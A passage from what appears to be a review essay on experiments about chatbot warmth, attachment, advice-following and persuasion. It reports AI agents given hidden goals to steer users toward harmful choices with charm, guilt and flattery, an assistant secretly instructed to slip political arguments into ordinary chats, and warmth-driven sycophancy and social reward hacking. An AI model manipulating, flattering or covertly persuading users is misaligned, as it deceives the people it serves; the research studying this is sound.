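Some of the most consistent drops came from chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user. One reply opens with "Well, my darling" and then discusses critical thinking. Most people would find that odd from a stranger, but someone who has used a companion chatbot for a year may want to be called darling. The raters also saw some real conversations that Replika users had posted online, and rated the chatbots in them 0.45 points less natural on a five-point scale than those in the simulated conversations. Presumably many of the users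 who posted them felt otherwise. An outsider's distaste is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot affects the person talking to it, as Anthis and colleagues acknowledge.

The study didn't measure persuasion either, but it is evidence against the simple theory that companion-like behaviour makes everyone like a chatbot and therefore trust it. If such behaviour increases influence, it may do so only for people who welcome it.

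### Closeness within fifteen minutes

People can feel close to an AI after a short conversation if the conversation is personal enough. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested this with 492 students in Germany. They used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. After about 15 minutes, participants rated how close they felt to their partner.

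All the replies were written in advance. Half came from students who had answered the same questions, and half came from PaLM 2, an older Google model, which had answered as six invented students. The researchers varied whether the questions were small talk or more emotional. For the emotional questions, they also varied whether they told participants that the partner was a human or an AI.

When participants believed that they were talking to a human, the AI's answers to the emotional questions made them feel closer than the real students' answers did. The AI's answers included more disclosures about feelings and relationships, which seems to explain the difference. Participants who were told that their partner was an AI still felt some closeness, but less. They also wrote shorter answers, which the researchers interpret as lower motivation to engage.

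All the replies were written in advance, so the partner never responded to what the participant said. Some closeness formed even without this responsiveness, which distinguishes a chatbot from a television host. A chatbot that remembers a student's answer about her father and asks about him later might produce more closeness.

The labels are also useful for studying persuasion, because they changed how close people felt without changing the replies, whereas a warmer script changes both. Researchers could add a persuasive message after the task and see whether the people who felt closer were more likely to accept it. The labels could affect persuasion in other ways, though, since people may consider an AI more knowledgeable or less honest than a fellow student. Closeness was the main outcome in Kleinert and colleagues' study, so their results don't show whether feeling closer makes people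 easier to persuade.

### Influence without extra liking

None of the three studies that allow a rough check clearly shows that the chatbots that changed people's minds were better liked than those that didn't. We would expect that pattern if people had to like a chatbot before it could influence them.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

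Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only some participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings after the neutral conversations barely changed. Some of the movement could be regression to the mean, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. The neutral scenarios are a weak check on this because their ratings already averaged about 5.5, so regression would have changed them little. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

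Participants didn't rate the persuasive chatbot as significantly more likable or more convincing than the neutral one. These ratings aren't enough to support the researchers' inference that people hadn't noticed its influence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and like it just as much. Fifty-three people are also too few to establish that the two chatbots were equally liked. The study does show that the shift can occur without a clear difference in liking.

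Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems about either purchases or emotional difficulties such as conflicts. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. The first agent tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques, including charm, guilt and making the user feel good.

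In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent, 41.5% with the manipulative agent that had the list of techniques, and 12.8% with the helpful agent. In the financial problems, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agents. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in the financial problems, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are well below 60%.

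The agent given explicit techniques did no better at changing decisions than the simpler manipulative agent, so charm and flattery don't seem to have been decisive. But the simpler agent could also have been charming, which weakens the comparison. The techniques may also have made people suspicious. In the financial problems, 28.9% of those who talked to the agent given the techniques mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the simpler manipulative agent and none for the helpful one.

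Sabour and colleagues asked people how helpful the agents were, but not how much they liked them. The share who considered the manipulative agents helpful ranged from 76% to 87%, and the helpful agent scored at least as well in both kinds of problem. People were evidently willing to take harmful advice from an agent they found no more helpful than an honest one.

In four experiments, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when a chatbot gives them good reason to stop trusting it (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*). Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four rounds, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the last round, it argued against whatever answer the participant had given.

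The first experiment had 123 American undergraduates, who learned the correct answer after each round. In the last round, participants changed their answers 95% of the time with an assistant that had always been right and 61% of the time with one that had always been wrong. They liked the wrong assistant less, but still switched more often with it than the roughly 40% the researchers expected by chance. That baseline is high because the researchers had chosen a question the participant was unsure about.

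Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. In the second experiment, with 128 students, the success rates were 90% for the assistant that had always been right and 89% for the one that had always been wrong. The third experiment made persuasion harder by ending with a question that the participant had answered correctly and confidently. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant talked 48% of people out of the right answer, against 38% for the consistently right one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With feedback, the figures were 21% for the consistently wrong assistant and 67% for the consistently right one.

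These results suggest that people place a lot of trust in an unfamiliar assistant and withdraw it only when they learn about its mistakes. A bond might therefore have its largest effect after mistakes, by making people slower to withdraw their trust, though the experiments didn't test this. Someone who is fond of a chatbot might excuse four wrong answers that would put off a new user.

Liking may still have contributed to persuasion in these experiments. In the fourth, participants found the AI both more persuasive and more likable than human advisers. Across all four, assistants that flattered people were more successful, and the odds of persuading someone were about 2.5 times as high when the assistant's opening reply included flattery. Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so assistants may have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree. The fourth experiment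 used a newer model that flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor on the same questions. When the newer model had been right earlier, it still changed 90% of participants' answers in the last round.

### Minutes of warmth and months of attachment

A chatbot can write warmly without the reader becoming attached to it. A volunteer who has discussed flood barriers with a chatbot for ten minutes has had no chance to start relying on it for comfort or to miss it. In the flood-barrier experiment, the warm wording didn't even increase trust, so the experiment can't show what effect greater trust would have.

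A single session also leaves out several ways a bond could lead to influence. Participants can't come back every evening, and ten minutes with a chatbot won't distance them from sceptical friends. They have no relationship to protect, so fear of loss can have little effect, although experiments on farewell messages do examine whether a chatbot can delay people who are about to leave. Single-session experiments can therefore test mainly trust in the source and the use of personal details, and their results give little reason to expect large effects from either.

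A user may also interpret the same words differently as her relationship with a chatbot develops. At first, praise may seem like a sales pitch. Once she is attached, she may take it as sincere because the chatbot has been kind to her for months, or she may have heard "Great question" so often that she no longer notices it.

The colder chatbots in these experiments were not very cold, which makes an effect of warmth harder to find. Participants in the flood-barrier study rated even the plain assistants above the midpoint for warmth. Of the simulated conversations whose instructions didn't ask for a validating remark, 57% contained one anyway. The experiments therefore compare ordinary chatbot friendliness with slightly more friendliness. A curt assistant might persuade fewer people.

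Outside the laboratory, a warmer chatbot may also give different advice. Yazan and colleagues held the arguments constant to isolate the effect of tone, but they cite research finding that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to agree with the user. If a warm companion chatbot also tends to agree, it may strengthen views its user already holds. Experiments on changing people's minds would not measure this effect.

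Kleinert and colleagues excluded students who had mental health problems or were in psychiatric treatment, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people whom the experiment might distress. These precautions are sensible, but they may have excluded some of the people whom a bond with a chatbot would affect most.

Single sessions don't necessarily underestimate influence, though. Participants in the wrong-assistant experiments trusted the chatbot from the start and lost trust when they saw its errors, so months of use could also reduce its influence where users notice its mistakes. Users will probably trust a chatbot somewhat less after it recommends a bad restaurant, but they may never find out that it misjudged a sister.

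### Filling in the interaction formula

These experiments can give a good measure of a message's effect on people without a bond to the chatbot, but none of them measures its effect on people with one, and the interaction formula requires both.

| Experiment | What stands in for a bond | Comparison available | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nothing | No persuasive conversation | Effect of arguments on people without a bond |
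| Teng and colleagues | Nothing | Neutral conversation | Same, for moral judgements |
| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing | Helpful adviser | Effect of a hidden goal on people without a bond |
| Jones and colleagues | Nothing | Chance, bare hints or human advisers | Effect of advice after a good or bad record |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm wording | Same arguments in plain wording | Whether warm wording changes the effect of arguments |
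| Kleinert and colleagues | Felt closeness | Human or AI label | Whether a label changes closeness |
| Anthis and colleagues | Companion-like transcripts | Ordinary transcripts | Whether observers like and trust the chatbot |

The flood-barrier experiment comes closest to the full formula, with "warm" in place of "bond", but it lacks the two groups without a message because everyone heard the arguments. Suppose a friendly chat on any topic raises people's confidence in everyone, including experts, by 3 points. The warm assistant's arguments would then have lowered confidence by 7 points, and the friendliness would have offset 3 of them. Two more groups chatting about something unrelated, one with a warm assistant and the other with a plain one, would have shown whether this happened.

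In the second wrong-assistant experiment, an assistant that people had no bond with already changed 90% of answers, so a bond could have added at most 10 percentage points. A study of attachment needs a message that persuades fewer people, such as those used to try to talk people out of answers they were sure of.

A single session could provide all four terms for early closeness, though not for attachment. Researchers could have participants answer either personal or small-talk questions with a chatbot, then have the chatbot argue for a new parking charge to half of each group. If the chatbot could use what it had learned in the personal conversation, researchers couldn't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of knowing more about the participant. Replies written in advance, like those in the German experiments, would prevent that. To study people with an established bond, or at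 least a history with the chatbot, researchers have to recruit existing users, as a trial about universal basic income did.

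## Trials lasting days or weeks: attachment, reliance and advice

Researchers need trials lasting days or weeks to observe people becoming attached to a chatbot. These trials provide good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it, and that many people say they act on a chatbot's advice. They provide much less evidence that people act on the advice because they are attached.

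*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these trials, conducted at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Hannah Rose Kirk also led the earlier paper on socioaffective alignment.

### Setting a dose of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control a chatbot's friendliness in a month-long trial. A language model processes text in layers and represents the text at each layer as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to shift the model's replies toward a trait such as friendliness. The usual method is to instruct the chatbot to be friendly, but phrases like "quite warm" and "very warm" don't produce evenly spaced levels of friendliness, and a participant can undo the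 instruction by asking the chatbot to talk differently.

To build theirs, they had language models write thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship with the user, by joking, claiming emotions or past experiences, confiding something or showing interest in the user's life. The other avoided a relationship and kept to the task. A training procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. If *h* is the model's own list of numbers at the chosen layer and *v* is the vector, the steered model continues from:

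*h* + λ*v*

The trial used five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with the dose, λ, set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at 1 it was warmest, and at −1 it was coldest and most formal. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

The vector was also hard to override. When simulated users asked friendly models to act more like a tool, models that relied on written instructions dropped 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Such requests changed the scores of strongly steered models (λ of 1.5 or −1.5) by less than 0.25 points.

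The vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warmer chatbots probably still agreed with people more. This makes any effect on advice harder to interpret, because a man who already wants to leave his job will find it easy to follow a chatbot's advice to leave, whether or not he is fond of the chatbot.

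### Twenty conversations in four weeks

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues chose 2,028 adults to match the UK census. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations.

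Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later for the final questionnaire. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty. Comparisons between the two trials are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between doses within the main trial.

Most results compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones. Few people outside a laboratory use a deliberately cold chatbot, so these differences are probably larger than those between an ordinary chatbot and a warmer one. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28.

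### Growing attachment

Participants answered questions about attachment once a week on scales from 0 to 100. The central measure was separation distress, meaning how sad they felt when their conversations ended. They rated how much they wanted an AI's company in the future only at the start and end of the month.

| Outcome | Warm chatbot compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with policy |
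|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Wish for AI company in future | +5.83 | +7.37 |

Because the researchers assigned both the dose and the topic, these effects come from the chatbot and the conversation rather than from the kind of person who seeks out a warm chatbot. A 6-point rise in sadness is modest, but it came from short conversations that participants were paid to have with a chatbot they hadn't chosen.

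Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access and any conversation might be their last with the chatbot. In the second week, they could still expect to talk to it again the next day. This timing suggests that the scale measures what it is meant to measure, but it also makes the rise poor evidence that the bond deepened steadily over the month.

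To avoid relying only on self-reported feelings, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish the study at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-conversation trial. Those who said goodbye after the month also reported much more separation distress, averaging 65.6 points against 35.9.

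The 28% figure shows that many people will say goodbye to a chatbot they have met only once, presumably from politeness or curiosity. Warm chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (0.5), and people found the warmest chatbot less appealing than the moderately warm one. This fits the CompanionSim experiments, in which observers disliked chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user. A shorter study that compares only a plain chatbot with a very warm one might therefore find no difference between them, even though a moderately warm one would have had an effect. The typical 2025 model, at 0.28, was already fairly close to the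 dose that produced the most attachment.

### Liking it less and missing it more

In the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm chatbots and come to like the cold ones more. They also felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warm chatbots. But they were still sadder to lose the warm ones and were more interested in AI companionship in future.

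These findings give some support to the worry about social reward hacking, in which an AI wins a user's approval but harms them in the long run. If a developer trains a chatbot on ratings of single conversations, those ratings will overstate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot over time. A month with a warm chatbot also did not measurably improve people's emotional health or social lives compared with a month with a cold one.

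Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to addiction, in which people may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Gausen goes further and calls the pattern addiction-like. The evidence that this happens within individuals is weaker than these descriptions suggest. Over the month, 23.4% of participants came to like the chatbot less but feel more separation distress, which Kirk's team treats as a sign of dependency. But liking fell for 42.5% of participants and distress rose for 68.2%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 29% of participants would have shown both (0.425 × 0.682). The observed share is lower, so it isn't by itself evidence of a distinct group of people who are becoming dependent.

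The comparison between the assigned groups is more informative. This pattern was 5 percentage points more common among people assigned a warm chatbot than among those assigned a cold one. It was 8 points more common among people who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot than among those who discussed policy with a cold one. The measure counts even a slight drop in liking.

Gausen treats relationship-seeking as one of three ways AI can influence people, alongside persuasion and deception. By that definition, the trial showed influence, because a warm chatbot made people want more of its company. Different evidence is needed to tell whether the warmth also made them more likely to believe the chatbot or do what it suggested.

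### What the reliance scale asks

The trial's closest measure of whether people followed the chatbot is its reliance score. The score combines whether participants had wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, had acted on its advice, and had used information it gave them. Wanting to talk about a problem is closer to attachment than to compliance, so part of any rise in the score could occur without the chatbot's advice changing what anyone did.

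Warm chatbots raised this score by 2.71 points out of 100, which was only just statistically significant. Participants rated the warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.22 points. They therefore seem to have relied slightly more on the warm chatbots without finding them more helpful. A bond could explain this, but so could the warm chatbots' greater sycophancy.

The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as warmth did. This is unsurprising, because someone who discusses insomnia every day gets more advice to act on than someone who discusses rail fares. But emotional topics had no clear effect on separation distress, while warmth had a fairly large effect on distress and a small one on reliance. If attachment were the main cause of reliance, distress and reliance would probably have risen and fallen together more closely. The comparison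 is only suggestive, since the scales measure different things and may not be equally sensitive.

The steering vector changed the chatbot's jokes, its claims about itself, its interest in the user and probably its readiness to agree. Any of these could have affected reliance directly, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that each 6 points of distress produces 2.7 points of reliance.

Some of the largest differences in reliance were between groups of people rather than between chatbots. Heavy users of AI scored 11.2 points higher on reliance than people who had rarely or never used it, and 11.4 points higher on separation distress. The researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user, so these differences may reflect a general fondness for AI. Kirk and colleagues also ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people responded more strongly to a warm chatbot combined with emotional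 topics. None of the results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, though such differences are hard to detect even in a trial of this size. Heavy users and some other groups scored higher with every sort of chatbot, like the trusting people in the earlier hypothetical example, who followed advice whether or not they were attached.

### Belief that AI is conscious

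Using a warm chatbot for a month did change one belief about the wider world, namely whether AI is conscious. Participants rated how far they believed that AI systems are conscious, are self-aware, and feel emotions, pleasure and pain. Those who had used warm chatbots scored 4.93 points higher than those who had used cold ones, and 11 points higher on whether AI *seems* conscious. Most people remained sceptical, and a single conversation had no such effect.

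The warm chatbots claimed to have feelings and experiences, such as happy memories, although none set out to argue for AI consciousness. Someone who talked to one every weekday for a month would have heard such claims many times, and repetition alone can make a claim seem truer. These claims seem more likely than attachment to have contributed to the belief that AI really is conscious. Attachment peaked at the moderate dose of warmth, but the belief kept rising up to the warmest dose. If attachment had caused the belief, it should have peaked at the moderate dose too. However, the trial did not vary the chatbots' claims about themselves separately from the rest of their warm behaviour.

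### Five days of advice about relationships

A chatbot might influence users through what it knows about them instead of through affection. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a strained friendship, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They varied what the chatbot knew about each person. For one group, the chatbot started each day knowing nothing about the participant. For another, it received summaries of their previous conversations. For the rest, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events.

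People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, by about 0.19 SD a day on the researchers' measure. Personalisation did not add to this effect, even though participants noticed it. Average closeness differed by no more than 0.08 SD between any two groups. In Kirk's trial, too, access to earlier conversations had no effect on most outcomes. Participants there also tended to think the warm chatbots knew more about them, even when those chatbots had no access to earlier conversations.

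Participants also said they were more willing to accept and act on the chatbot's advice as the days passed. Closeness might explain this, but so might their opinions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, which rose at almost the same rate. Someone who has received five sensible answers has good reason to take the sixth more seriously, and may also grow fond of the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that spent the week without a chatbot, so some of the change may also have come from answering the same questionnaire five times.

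On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the other group, by 0.35 and 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. This can't easily explain the result for the group whose chatbot used past conversations, because there were none on the first day. The researchers point out that both personalised chatbots also had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may have made the advice less appealing regardless of what information the chatbots had.

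After the fifth session, the researchers tested participants' behaviour as well as recording what they said. Participants had to come up with alternative uses for a household item, and an AI offered both plausible and impossible suggestions. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so they had a reason to reject the impossible ones. Those with personalised chatbots accepted no more impossible suggestions than the other participants.

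The group whose chatbot used past conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the unpersonalised group, by about half a suggestion, or 0.17 SD. Akbulut and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran, so it may be a chance result. If it is real, affection is an unlikely explanation, because this group felt no closer to the chatbot. Accepting more plausible suggestions also isn't necessarily a failing. It would be more worrying if people had tolerated bad suggestions. The trial did not detect this, but it was designed to detect effects of 0.3 SD and could easily have missed smaller ones.

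### Following advice after one conversation

People can follow a chatbot's advice on serious matters without having formed a bond with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies and interests. Two or three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

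In the comparison group, 59.5% said the same. A chat about hobbies can easily include advice, such as to join a running club, and such advice is often pleasant to follow. The 16-point difference is therefore a better guide than the headline figure to what the advice sessions added. But it still doesn't show what share of people changed their behaviour because of the chatbot, since a man who was told to walk more and was going to do so anyway could truthfully say that he followed the advice. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to ask whether people who weren't given the same advice also did what it recommended.

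Participants were about as likely to act on advice with large consequences as on advice with small ones, and 62% of those with the most serious problems said they had taken the advice. Luettgau and colleagues judged the seriousness of a problem partly from participants' own ratings and partly with another language model, which also rated the consequences of the advice. They did not assign participants to mild or severe problems.

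They did assign personalisation, meaning whether GPT-4o had access to information that participants had given about themselves. With access, 77.7% of participants reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The observed difference arose before a bond had time to develop, and it is similar to the small effect of personalisation on political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

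If three-quarters of people already follow advice from a chatbot they have used once, attachment has limited room to increase that share. It might have more effect on whether people follow advice they are inclined to reject, or on how often they ask for advice.

### Friends and other advisers

A bond could also increase a chatbot's influence by drawing people away from friends who would have questioned its advice. Guingrich and Graziano tested part of this idea in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to text with a companion chatbot or play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

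That is some reassurance, but ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends. A simple comparison of two groups this size would also reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more. Some people did report that the chatbot had affected their relationships with family and friends, and they tended to see it as more humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that seeing a chatbot as humanlike helps to explain its social effects. But they measured this perception rather than assigning it, and someone who tends to find emotional meaning in everyday events might both see a chatbot as more human and report larger effects from using it.

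Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial in 2025. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations over four weeks. Participants who talked longer tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end of the trial, and to spend less time with other people. Those who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent. The researchers did not assign how long people talked or how much they trusted the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations as much as the reverse.

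Akbulut and colleagues studied second opinions more directly by asking people how comfortable they would be seeking advice from various sources. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Two of the three groups were also less comfortable asking people than before the study. The third group, whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile, showed no such decline for friends and experts, and its difference from the unpersonalised group was statistically significant for experts.

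The researchers suggest, but did not test, that advice drawn from a large file of personal data feels more mechanical, so people are less inclined to treat the chatbot as a substitute for a human adviser. The decline was measured over time, with no chatbot-free group for comparison. It also concerns how comfortable people expected to feel, which may not predict what they do. For example, a participant may say he would rather not ask his brother about a divorce but still call him that evening.

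### A new chatbot for companion users

Most people in these trials started with a chatbot they had never used. Someone who already has a companion may respond differently to a new one. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then asked 110 of them to talk to a generic chatbot, called Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their opinions of the two began to converge. Their opinion of their own companion also strongly predicted their opinion of Study Bot.

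The result suggests that people's feelings about a companion come partly from their own expectations and habits, and that they can carry these over to another chatbot fairly quickly. If so, a person who loses a companion might soon accept a replacement, including one from a company with different interests. But the study had no comparison group of people without companions, who might also have warmed to Study Bot by the third week. About a quarter of the participants also dropped out. If those who disliked the bot were more likely to leave, opinions of it would have seemed to improve even if nobody had changed their mind.

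Hwang and colleagues hope researchers can use this method to study companionship without access to private company data. It might also work for studying persuasion, since a researcher can decide exactly what Study Bot recommends. The researcher would still need to check that participants had become attached to the bot, because people can describe two chatbots in similar terms but miss only one.

### The same suggestion for attached and unattached users

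None of these trials has reported how attached and unattached users respond to the same suggestion. Five of the six randomly assigned some factor, but none randomly assigned attachment itself.

| Trial | Assigned at random | Chosen by participants or only measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | Each person's attachment, and earlier use of AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Type of personalisation | Growth in closeness and willingness to take advice |
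| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice or hobby chat, and personalisation | Whether people acted on the advice |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | How humanlike the chatbot seemed |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Time spent talking, and trust |
| Hwang and colleagues | Nothing | Opinions of both chatbots |

The household-item task came close, since everyone did the same task after five days of conversation and had already rated how close they felt to the chatbot. But the main analysis compares the two personalised groups with the unpersonalised one, and all three groups felt equally close to the chatbot. Sorting participants by closeness would bring back the problem that trusting people may both feel closer and accept more suggestions.

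Kirk's team has collected data that could reveal more about chatbots' influence. Every week, participants in the main trial talked with their chatbot about a moral dilemma, whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they were willing to continue with the study. The researchers also recorded participants' support for policies before and after the political conversations. The paper reports none of the results on attitudes or donations, and the team says it will publish its analyses of influence separately.

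Those results could supply some of the terms in the interaction formula, with an assigned level of warmth in place of a bond. If people assigned warm chatbots gave more to charity after discussing it with them, that could not be because they were more generous or trusting to begin with. It could still be because of the wording, since the steering that made a chatbot friendly all month would also make its appeal for a donation friendlier. Comparing the first week with the fourth would help, because the wording would be equally warm in both but people would have had much longer to become attached by the fourth. If the warm chatbots' advantage grew, that would be some evidence for attachment, although people might also respond differently to a request they had heard three times before.

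A null result would be hard to interpret. The warm and cold groups differed by only about 6 points in separation distress. If each extra point of distress added 0.1 points to a message's effect on a 100-point scale, the warm group would move only 0.6 points more than the cold group. With about 800 people in each group and an SD of 20 points for changes in opinion, the margin of error for one week's task would be about 2 points either way. Attachment could therefore matter a good deal for people who have used a companion for years, yet make no detectable difference among volunteers who have used one for a month.

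## Persuasion by a chatbot people already use

People may trust a chatbot they have used for weeks more than a new one, and it has many more chances to influence them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such a chatbot in a field experiment. The chatbot barely changed people's opinions when it argued covertly during ordinary use. A single openly persuasive conversation with a different chatbot changed their opinions about ten times as much.

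### Four weeks of use, then a hidden instruction

The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a daily news digest. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people signed up. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences from it, so the new assistant knew something about them from the start. For four weeks the researchers paid people to use the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

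They then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 632 people kept the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

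The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and then to add a sentence or two for or against universal basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. For example, a man who asked how to budget after losing shifts at work might get a useful answer that ended by mentioning how a basic income would cushion such losses.

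Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. They expected both features to make persuasion easier.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI, talked to a chatbot embedded in the survey, and then answered the questions again. The chatbot argued against the UBI views of participants in the third group and chatted with everyone else about autumn. The open persuasion therefore came from an unfamiliar chatbot, not from the assistant people had been using for twelve weeks.

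| | Covert arguments | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Familiar assistant | Chatbot in the survey |
| Shift toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Time between argument and survey question | Up to eight weeks | Minutes |

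The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

The difference in timing makes the open conversation look better than it otherwise might. The researchers planned another survey four weeks later to see how long the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of one model's effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation's effect would fall to about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

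An earlier test on the same platform suggests that the hidden instruction wasn't the main obstacle to persuasion in the UBI experiment. In the third week, the researchers secretly told some people's assistants to argue that social media is good for mental health, and told the others to give a balanced account. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The first group's attitudes to social media were 0.17 SD more favourable than the second group's that week and 0.10 SD more favourable three weeks later. By the final survey, the difference had almost disappeared. A familiar assistant could therefore change opinions covertly, at least for a while, when people were paid to discuss the subject with it.

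### Few openings and weak mentions

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paying people to discuss a topic guarantees that they receive the message, but the covert assistant had to wait for a chance to deliver it.

The assistant found few openings to bring up UBI. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. About 18 of these contained a message that could plausibly have led to UBI, and the assistant raised the subject in only about two. Four in ten people never saw it mentioned.

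After five weeks the assistant had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Other political subjects would have been harder to introduce. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, but immigration in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

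The overall effect of 0.034 SD is an average that includes people who never received an argument. Assignment to the covert group raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

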